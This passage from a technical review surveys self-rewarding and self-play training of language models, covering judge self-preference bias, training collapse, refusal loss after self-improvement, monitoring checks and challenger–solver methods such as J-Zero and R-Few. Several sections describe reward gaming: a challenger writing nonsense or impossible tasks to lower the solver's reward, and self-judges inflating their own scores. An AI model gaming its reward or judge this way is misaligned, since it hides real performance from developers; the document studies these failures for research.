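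Some judges underrate their own answers. *UDA* (2025) found that on Arena-Hard, models' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below other judges' ratings to 90% above them. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated the effect of labels from that of writing style by having judges score selections instead of written text. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made a selection. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labeling it as another's lowered it, even when the label was false.

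Removing model names from an evaluation is an easy precaution, but an answer's style may still show which model wrote it. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in a common style, the excess self-preference of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, asking the judge to compare answers on one quality at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Asking the judge to reason before choosing is less dependable, since Roytburg and colleagues found that this increased self-preference in several Qwen models.

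None of these corrections replaces human raters. A useful final test is to have people compare the old and new models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one, on prompts not used for training or choosing the checkpoint. The raters should be people other than the researchers, whereas Yuan and colleagues rated the answers themselves.

### Performance that rises and then falls

A run can also improve a model and then make it worse. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on competitive programming. A program ran the model's code and gave a reward of 1 if the code passed the tests and 0 otherwise. Most of the training used REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO that does not compare each answer's reward with its group's average.

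In a single 200-step run, the larger model's pass rate rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps but was close to zero by the end. Lin then started new runs from saved checkpoints. The run from step 50 finished at 81%, while the run from step 150 finished at zero. Penalizing distance from a reference model did not help. In three successive 50-step stages, the penalized models finished every stage at 10% or below.

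The main experiments used ten stages of 20 steps each. With the 7-billion-parameter model and REINFORCE, the pass rate averaged 34.3% at a stage's peak and 16.6% at its end, a fall of almost 18 points. With GRPO, the averages were 36.9% and 20.4%, a fall of 16.5 points. GRPO's advantage was that more of the progress carried over from one stage to the next.

Some of this average fall could be chance, because the peak is the highest of 20 noisy readings. If each reading had a standard error of five points, the highest would be about nine points above the true level even if the model never changed. Chance can't explain the 200-step run, but the average gap may overstate the size of a typical collapse.

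Lin's early-stopping rule starts each stage from the previous stage's best checkpoint. It also caps the new stage at three steps more than the previous stage took to peak, with the cap kept between 8 and 20 steps. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's pass rate at the end of all ten stages.

| Training method | Early stopping | Final pass rate (%) | 95% interval | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
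| REINFORCE | No | 11.8 | 5.2–18.3 | 5 |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 22.2 | 14.1–28.0 | 3 |
| GRPO | No | 20.7 | 15.7–25.1 | 5 |
| GRPO | Yes | 17.0 | 0.0–28.1 | 3 |

Early stopping and GRPO each appear to help. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the final pass rate was 4.9% with plain REINFORCE, 8.2% with early stopping and 6.8% with GRPO. Combining early stopping with GRPO gave no clear benefit. Two of the three combined runs beat the matching GRPO runs by about three points, but the third fell to zero in its last stage.

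These controls may only have limited the damage. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 25.0% on one of Lin's held-out tests, higher than any final average in the table. Scores also varied a lot between tests. After five stages of plain REINFORCE, the model scored 12.3% on one set of Python problems and 41.5% on another.

### Choosing when to stop a self-judged run

Lin's reward came from running code, so the policy was not exploiting a lenient judge. Training can evidently be unstable even with an accurate reward, but the accurate reward did make the fall visible. A self-judge may keep giving high scores throughout a collapse, so a stopping rule for self-judged training needs a separate measure, such as accuracy on problems with known answers.

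The exact timing is unlikely to carry over. Lin trained online, whereas the original self-rewarding method trains in rounds, so the nearest parallel there is a decline from one round to the next, as plain self-rewarding showed in the CREAM experiments. Online runs need frequent checks, because a checkpoint every 200 steps, as in Yuan and colleagues' DPO runs, would have missed the whole rise in Lin's experiment.

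It is reasonable to keep every checkpoint, continue from the one that scores best on outside validation data, and stop when several checks in a row show no improvement. In the iterative DPO version, another round is hard to justify if the new model doesn't beat the previous one by more than the margin of error. The best checkpoint then needs to be tested on a fresh test set, because its validation score is probably too high, for the same reason that Lin's peaks are.

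### Safety before and after training

A validation score for mathematics or helpfulness can rise while the model becomes less safe. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) trained three small chat models for 500 steps with two self-improvement methods. EVOL-RL trains reasoning without labelled answers, and Absolute Zero has the model write and solve its own tasks. Before and after training, they tested whether the models refused 520 harmful requests. The table gives the refusal rates for EVOL-RL.

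| Model | Before (%) | After 500 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 99.0 | 69.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 98.7 | 75.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 96.2 | 72.1 |

Most of the loss came within 200 steps, and Absolute Zero produced a similar decline. Neither method rewards harmful answers, so the decline probably happened because nothing in the reward preserved refusals as training changed the weights. The experiment has no matching run with human-labelled answers, so it doesn't show that self-generated training is worse than other training on reasoning tasks.

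To preserve a model's refusals during training, Liu and colleagues propose identifying internal features that contribute strongly to refusing harmful requests and penalizing changes in how active those features are. Less than 2% of the features they examine fall into this group. The penalty kept refusal rates above 95% with little loss in the reasoning gains. A separate safety reward model preserved refusals only partly and reduced those gains.

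The method needs more testing before anyone relies on it. Liu and colleagues give two different values for the penalty's strength, 0.1 and 0.8. A strong penalty makes the model refuse more harmless requests. They describe keeping such refusals below 18%, which would still seriously inconvenience users.

Liu and colleagues name self-rewarding language models as a possible use for their method but did not test any. The original experiments did not test safety either, so it is uncertain whether self-rewarding causes a loss of similar size. Refusal rates measure only part of safety. An assessor should also read the answers the model gives to harmful requests, count refusals of harmless ones, and test separately for social bias, for example by changing only the group a prompt mentions.

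### Checks for each round

The warning signs below are rules of thumb, and no experiment has tested them together. An operator should record every measure before training and again after each round, or more often in online reinforcement learning.

| Check | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's agreement with held-out human rankings, including rankings of the current model's answers | Agreement falls by more than the margin of error or approaches 50% with ties left out | Return to the last reliable judge and freeze it, or use an external reward model |
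| Spread of scores | Scores bunch near the maximum, or the average rises while outside ratings do not | Stop training the judge and try a finer score, such as the probability of "Yes" |
| Answer length | Chosen answers are regularly longer than rejected ones, or answers grow without a gain in length-controlled win rate | Choose the shorter of two answers with similar scores, and compare models at similar lengths |
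| Tie rate | The share of prompts without a usable pair rises sharply | Read a sample of ties. If the answers differ in quality, improve the grading; if they don't, try harder prompts or stop |
| Overlap of chosen and rejected answers | The two are nearly identical, or outside raters can't tell which is better | Take rejected answers from the initial model, after checking that they are worse, or stop |
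| Tasks outside the seed, such as mathematics, factual recall and longer conversations | A score falls by more than the margin of error, and a repeat test confirms it | Return to the best earlier checkpoint and change the data or reward before continuing |
| Safety tests | The model refuses fewer harmful requests, gives more harmful answers, refuses more harmless requests or shows more social bias | Withhold the model from release, return to a safer checkpoint, add safety criteria or data, and repeat all the safety tests |

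## Replacing the seed prompts with prompts the model writes

The self-rewarding methods described so far take their prompts from a dataset or from a model that imitates one, so their results may depend on the requests in that dataset. Several newer methods also train a model to write the prompts. Researchers call this model the challenger and usually call the policy, which answers the prompts, the solver.

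Papers on these methods call them "data-free" or "zero data", meaning that training uses no existing collection of prompts. Each method still relies on something external, such as a reward model, a program that checks answers or a carefully written instruction.

### Language Self-Play

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) use one model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, as both challenger and solver. A long instruction turns it into the challenger by asking for a task that will test another model. The two roles have opposite goals:

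$$\min_{\pi_{\text{Ch}}}\; \max_{\pi_{\text{Sol}}}\; \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \pi_{\text{Ch}},\; a \sim \pi_{\text{Sol}}}\big[R(q,a)\big].$$

Here $R(q,a)$ is the reward for answer $a$ to task $q$. Training pushes the solver $\pi_{\text{Sol}}$ to raise the average reward and the challenger $\pi_{\text{Ch}}$ to lower it. The solver uses GRPO's advantages without dividing by the standard deviation. The challenger's advantage for a task is the average reward over all tasks minus the average reward for that task. If the answers to three tasks average 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the challenger's advantages are −0.3, 0 and +0.3, so it learns to write more tasks like the hardest one.

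The challenger can also lower the solver's score by writing nonsense. A penalty for moving far from the starting model discourages this, but some runs still degenerated. With one reward model, the solver began to answer most requests in Python, whatever the task.

Kuba and colleagues therefore added a self-reward. A frozen copy of the starting model scores each task and answer together on a seven-point rubric similar to the original method's. Two of the points depend mainly on the task, one for having an identifiable purpose and one for being clear and specific. The solver receives this score on top of its reward, and the challenger receives the average score for its task.

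Suppose answers to a clear task average a reward of 2 and a self-reward of 6, while answers to a garbled task average a reward of 0 and a self-reward of 1. Without the self-reward, the challenger gets −2 for the clear task and 0 for the garbled one. Adding the self-reward changes these to 4 and 1, so the challenger does better by writing the clear task.

The main reward $R$ comes from Skywork-Reward-V2, a separate reward model trained on outside preferences. Language Self-Play removes the seed prompts but brings back the kind of frozen reward model that Yuan and colleagues wanted to replace. Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model's judgment limits how good the solver can become. With the older reward model they used first, higher rewards did not lead to better AlpacaEval scores.

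For comparison, they trained the same model with GRPO on prompts from Alpaca. GPT-4o then judged each trained model's answers against the starting model's. The win rate was 40.9% for training on Alpaca, 40.6% for Language Self-Play, and 40.1% for Language Self-Play without the self-reward. Ties count separately, so a model no better than the starting one would win about a third of the time.

The model's own prompts therefore worked about as well as the dataset's. But Alpaca's prompts are machine-written too, so the result doesn't show that a model's own prompts can match requests from real users.

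Language Self-Play also improved the model that had already trained on Alpaca, raising its win rate from 40.9% to 43.1%. About 14 of the roughly 18 additional wins across the benchmark's 805 prompts came from Vicuna, a group of 80 conversational prompts on which the win rate rose from 28.7% to 46.3%. Performance fell on Koala, which contains requests typical of chatbot users. Kuba and colleagues suspect that it fell because the challenger's tasks were too orderly in style.

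The paper's example tasks also show a problem with making tasks harder. After 500 training steps, the challenger generated a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it generated a request for instructions for a submarine that dives to 100 metres on one scuba tank of air. Impossible requests like this can keep the solver's reward low without teaching it much.

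### Votes and hints instead of a reward model

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them, both starting from the same base model. The solver's majority answer serves as the label. If a share $p$ of the solver's answers match the majority, the challenger's reward is $1 - 2\,|p - \tfrac12|$, minus a penalty for repetitive questions. Before the penalty, a question with 50% agreement gets a reward of 1, and one with 90% agreement gets 0.2. After three rounds, Qwen3-8B-Base's average on general reasoning tests had risen by 3.81 points. R-Zero needs little outside input beyond instructions and a rule for comparing answers. However, it has the usual limits of voting, and its reward favours questions with weak agreement, where majority labels are least reliable. *Absolute Zero* (2025) avoids this problem by having the model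 write coding tasks and checking the answers by running code, but this limits it to tasks that a program can check.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, extend self-play to open-ended requests without a judge. Their challenger writes a request $q$ and a hint $h$, and the solver answers once with the hint and once without it. The challenger's reward measures how much the hint lowers the probability of the unaided answer, averaged over its $T$ tokens:

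$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\Big].$$

DPO then trains the solver to prefer the hinted answer, so that it learns to write such answers without the hint. Because $\delta$ measures only how much a hint changes an answer, a misleading hint can score as high as a useful one. Two rounds of G-Zero raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average over seven scores from 42.8 to 43.9, while R-Zero lowered it to 40.9. G-Zero still relies on a hand-written instruction that lists types of tasks and limits mathematics to about one request in six.

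### J-Zero: training the judge alongside the other roles

J-Zero uses a reward model as the judge, as Language Self-Play does, but keeps training it. Each round has four steps:

1. The challenger writes tasks, the solver answers each one several times, and the judge scores the answers from 0 to 1. The challenger's reward is 1 minus the average score, with a penalty for tasks that resemble others in the batch.
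2. The updated challenger writes a larger pool of tasks. Training keeps those on which the solver's answers differ most in score.
3. The solver trains on these tasks with GRPO, using the judge's score as the reward.
4. The judge trains on new preference pairs, using the Bradley-Terry formula.

The second step helps with impossible requests. If every answer to such a request scores 0.1, the challenger gets a reward of 0.9 for it before any penalty. But the scores have no spread, so the solver will probably never train on that request.

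Chu and colleagues label the judge's training pairs by how the answers were produced, rather than by the judge's own scores. Half of the pairs rank the solver's answer above the challenger's answer to the same task, because the solver has been trained to answer well and the challenger only to write difficult tasks.

In the other half of the pairs, an answer built from parts ranks above the solver's ordinary answer. The challenger splits a task into three to five parts, the solver answers each part, and the challenger combines the results. For a family trip to Paris, the parts were transport, hotels, activities, restaurants and the layout of the itinerary. These pairs are meant to expose the judge to answers better than the solver can write in one attempt.

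Chu and colleagues checked the labels by asking Claude Opus 4.8 which answer in each pair was better. The solver's answer beat the challenger's 87.9% of the time in the first round and about 66% of the time later. The recombined answer won only 21.1% of the time in the first round and less than half the time until the fourth, but later won 70% to 80% of the time.

At first, Claude disagreed with most of the labels on recombined answers. Because the two kinds of pair were equally common, only about 55% of all first-round labels matched Claude's choice, ignoring ties. Chu and colleagues explain that dividing a task helps only once the solver can handle the parts. It would make sense to leave out pairs with recombined answers until a spot check shows that those answers are usually better, but the researchers don't report trying this.

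The bad labels seem to have done little damage. During the first three rounds, J-Zero performed about as well as a version with a frozen judge, and the frozen-judge version then stopped improving. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B-Base. The verifiable tests cover mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following, and the unverifiable ones cover chat and creative writing.

| Training | Verifiable | Unverifiable |
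|---|---|---|
| None | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| G-Zero | 47.41 | 10.89 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero without recombined answers | 53.20 | 18.71 |
| J-Zero without solver-over-challenger pairs | 53.68 | 19.55 |
| J-Zero | 54.38 | 20.81 |

J-Zero gained 9.47 points on verifiable tasks and 11.23 on unverifiable ones. It improved through all ten rounds, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two. About two thirds of the unverifiable gain came from AlpacaEval, where the length-controlled win rate rose from 6.2% to 28.6%. On Arena-Hard, where the opponents are stronger, the average rose only from 1.7% to 3.5%.

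The judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, an independent test of reward models, also rose slightly, from 92.6% to 94.0%. Most of the gain was on pairs in which the better answer has the plainer style, where accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9%. This is some evidence that the judge learned about quality rather than just how to recognize recombined answers by their look.

### How much of J-Zero comes from zero data

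The judge scored 92.6% on RM-Bench before J-Zero began. Like Language Self-Play's reward model, it is a version of Skywork-Reward-V2. Although J-Zero uses no preference dataset of its own, its judge had already learned a great deal from one about which answers people prefer.

In the frozen-judge run, where the judge received no further training, the solver gained 7.8 of the 9.5 points on verifiable tasks and 6.8 of the 11.2 on unverifiable ones. Training the judge added the rest, which was substantial on unverifiable tasks. R-Zero and G-Zero had no external reward model, so J-Zero's lead over them comes partly from having one.

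The size of the judge-training effect is also uncertain. Further training added 2.8 points on unverifiable tasks and 0.6 on verifiable ones with a smaller Skywork judge, compared with 4.4 and 1.7 with the larger judge. When the judges were frozen, the smaller one led to a higher score on unverifiable tasks (19.6 against 16.4), so the choice of reward model made nearly as much difference as training it.

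Training also uses less obvious outside input. The challenger's instruction contains two hand-written examples, a request for a resignation email and a request for an explanation of a Kalman filter, a method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. Chu and colleagues also used benchmark scores to choose when to stop each method, so the reported results are probably a little high for all of them.

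J-Zero helped much less when the solver was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. The gains were 1.9 points on verifiable tasks and 0.4 on unverifiable ones. Part of the improvement in the Qwen base models may therefore have come from learning to behave like a chat assistant, which they could also have learned from ordinary prompts.

The most important comparison missing from J-Zero's experiments is with a method that uses seed prompts. The baselines include neither the original self-rewarding method nor a successor such as Meta-Rewarding. A direct test would keep J-Zero's solver and judge but replace the challenger's tasks with prompts based on Open Assistant. Without such a comparison, the experiments can't show that removing the seed prompts improved anything.

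### Documents and small human samples

In *SPICE* (2025), the challenger works from a large collection of documents instead of a set of prompts. It reads a passage and writes a question whose answer is in the text, and the solver answers without seeing the passage. As in R-Zero, the challenger gets the highest reward when about half of the sampled answers are right, but the correct answer comes from the document instead of a vote. Training can therefore correct the solver when its most common answer is wrong, provided that the challenger has read the passage correctly.

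*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a small sample of human data to R-Zero, and calls the result R-Few. The sample is 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. Each time the challenger writes a question, it gets up to five of these examples, and sometimes none so that it can still explore. The solver trains on both human and generated questions, except those that are easiest and hardest for it.

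The table gives average scores over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning. General-Reasoner is a model trained on all of WebInstruct.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| R-Few, 1% of the data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the data | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, all the data | 54.3 | 56.0 |

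Methods using either kind of outside material did better than R-Zero. The figures for SPICE and Absolute Zero come from SPICE's experiments, so small differences between those and the other rows may be due to differences in experimental setup.

With the larger model, R-Few slightly outperformed General-Reasoner using a twentieth of the human data. That lead came entirely from AMC, a mathematics competition. On the other eight tests, the two scored almost the same, which is still a good result for R-Few. With the smaller model, training on the full dataset was clearly better.

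The human examples also kept the variety of R-Few's questions roughly constant throughout training, and the questions stayed about the same length. In R-Zero's first 50 training steps, a measure of variety in wording fell from 35 to below 20. It rose again later, but mainly because the questions became much longer. Yu and colleagues infer that R-Zero's later questions were harder largely because they were long.

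### The learnable-information argument

In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) offer a general explanation for why self-play stalls. They argue that a loop can keep producing new data without giving the model anything more to learn.

To define what a model can learn from data $X$, they consider every predictor $P$ within a limit of $C$ parameters and $T$ computation, and choose the one that describes the data most briefly:

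$$P^{*} = \underset{P \in \mathcal{P}_{C,T}}{\arg\min}\;\Big\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \frac{1}{P(X)}\Big]\Big\}.$$

The first term, $|P|$, is the length of the predictor's description, and the second is the length of what it fails to predict. The learnable information is $|P^{*}|$, the amount of reusable structure the best predictor must contain. A thousand copies of "2 + 2 = 4" have little of it because a short rule covers them all. Random digits also have little because no rule helps predict them. Worked multiplication problems have more because predicting them requires a procedure, but they look like random digits to a model too small to hold it.

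This definition explains how self-play can work when the same weights produce every task and answer. Writing a problem can be much easier than solving it. For example, a challenger can multiply 53 by 61 and use the product, 3,233, as a factoring problem whose answer it already has. Training on such problems may teach the solver a skill that was only implicit in the model. Progress stops when the tasks become too easy, or so hard that they look like noise.

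Liu and colleagues conclude that lasting improvement has three requirements. Getting better at solving tasks must also make the model better at writing and checking them. The model must grow, or use more computation per answer, as the data gets richer. And the system must look for outside material that addresses its current weaknesses, because even a fixed collection of documents eventually contains nothing new for it to learn.

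Liu and colleagues' experiments support their diagnosis more than their remedy. On Absolute Zero's coding tasks, the estimated learnable information fluctuated sharply from round to round instead of rising steadily. The solver got worse, and the challenger's problems fell into a few patterns. These small experiments do not test whether a system that meets all three requirements would keep improving. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure is new and that learnable structure may be useless for the task. For example, a model could put a lot of effort into learning an arbitrary formatting scheme.

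J-Zero improved for ten rounds, which suggests that a model of fixed size can keep learning for longer than one might expect from this argument. But its judge started with outside information, so J-Zero is not a clean counterexample. Chu and colleagues cite the argument as a reason to avoid seed datasets, but Liu and colleagues apply it equally to systems that use no data.

### When to keep the seed

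A seed dataset is still the better choice when developers know what users will ask and can collect examples. A challenger writes the prompts that its instruction and reward encourage, which may be quite different from what users ask, as Language Self-Play's losses on Koala suggest. Real examples also give developers more control over what improves. When Yu and colleagues guided training with human data from one subject, the largest gains were usually in that subject.

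Seed prompts are also safer when the judge is unreliable. A challenger rewarded for low scores will produce tasks that the solver does badly, but also tasks on which the judge underrates good answers. Some ordinary prompts have this problem by chance, but the reward encourages the challenger to produce more of them. Developers would also have to add examples or instructions to get requests that a model should refuse, since J-Zero's challenger prompt doesn't ask for such requests.

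Self-written tasks make the most sense when a program can check the answers, or when training on existing prompts has stopped helping. Even then, giving the challenger some human examples is worthwhile. The 1% sample in R-Few had only about 2,300 examples, fewer than the original method's seed demonstrations.
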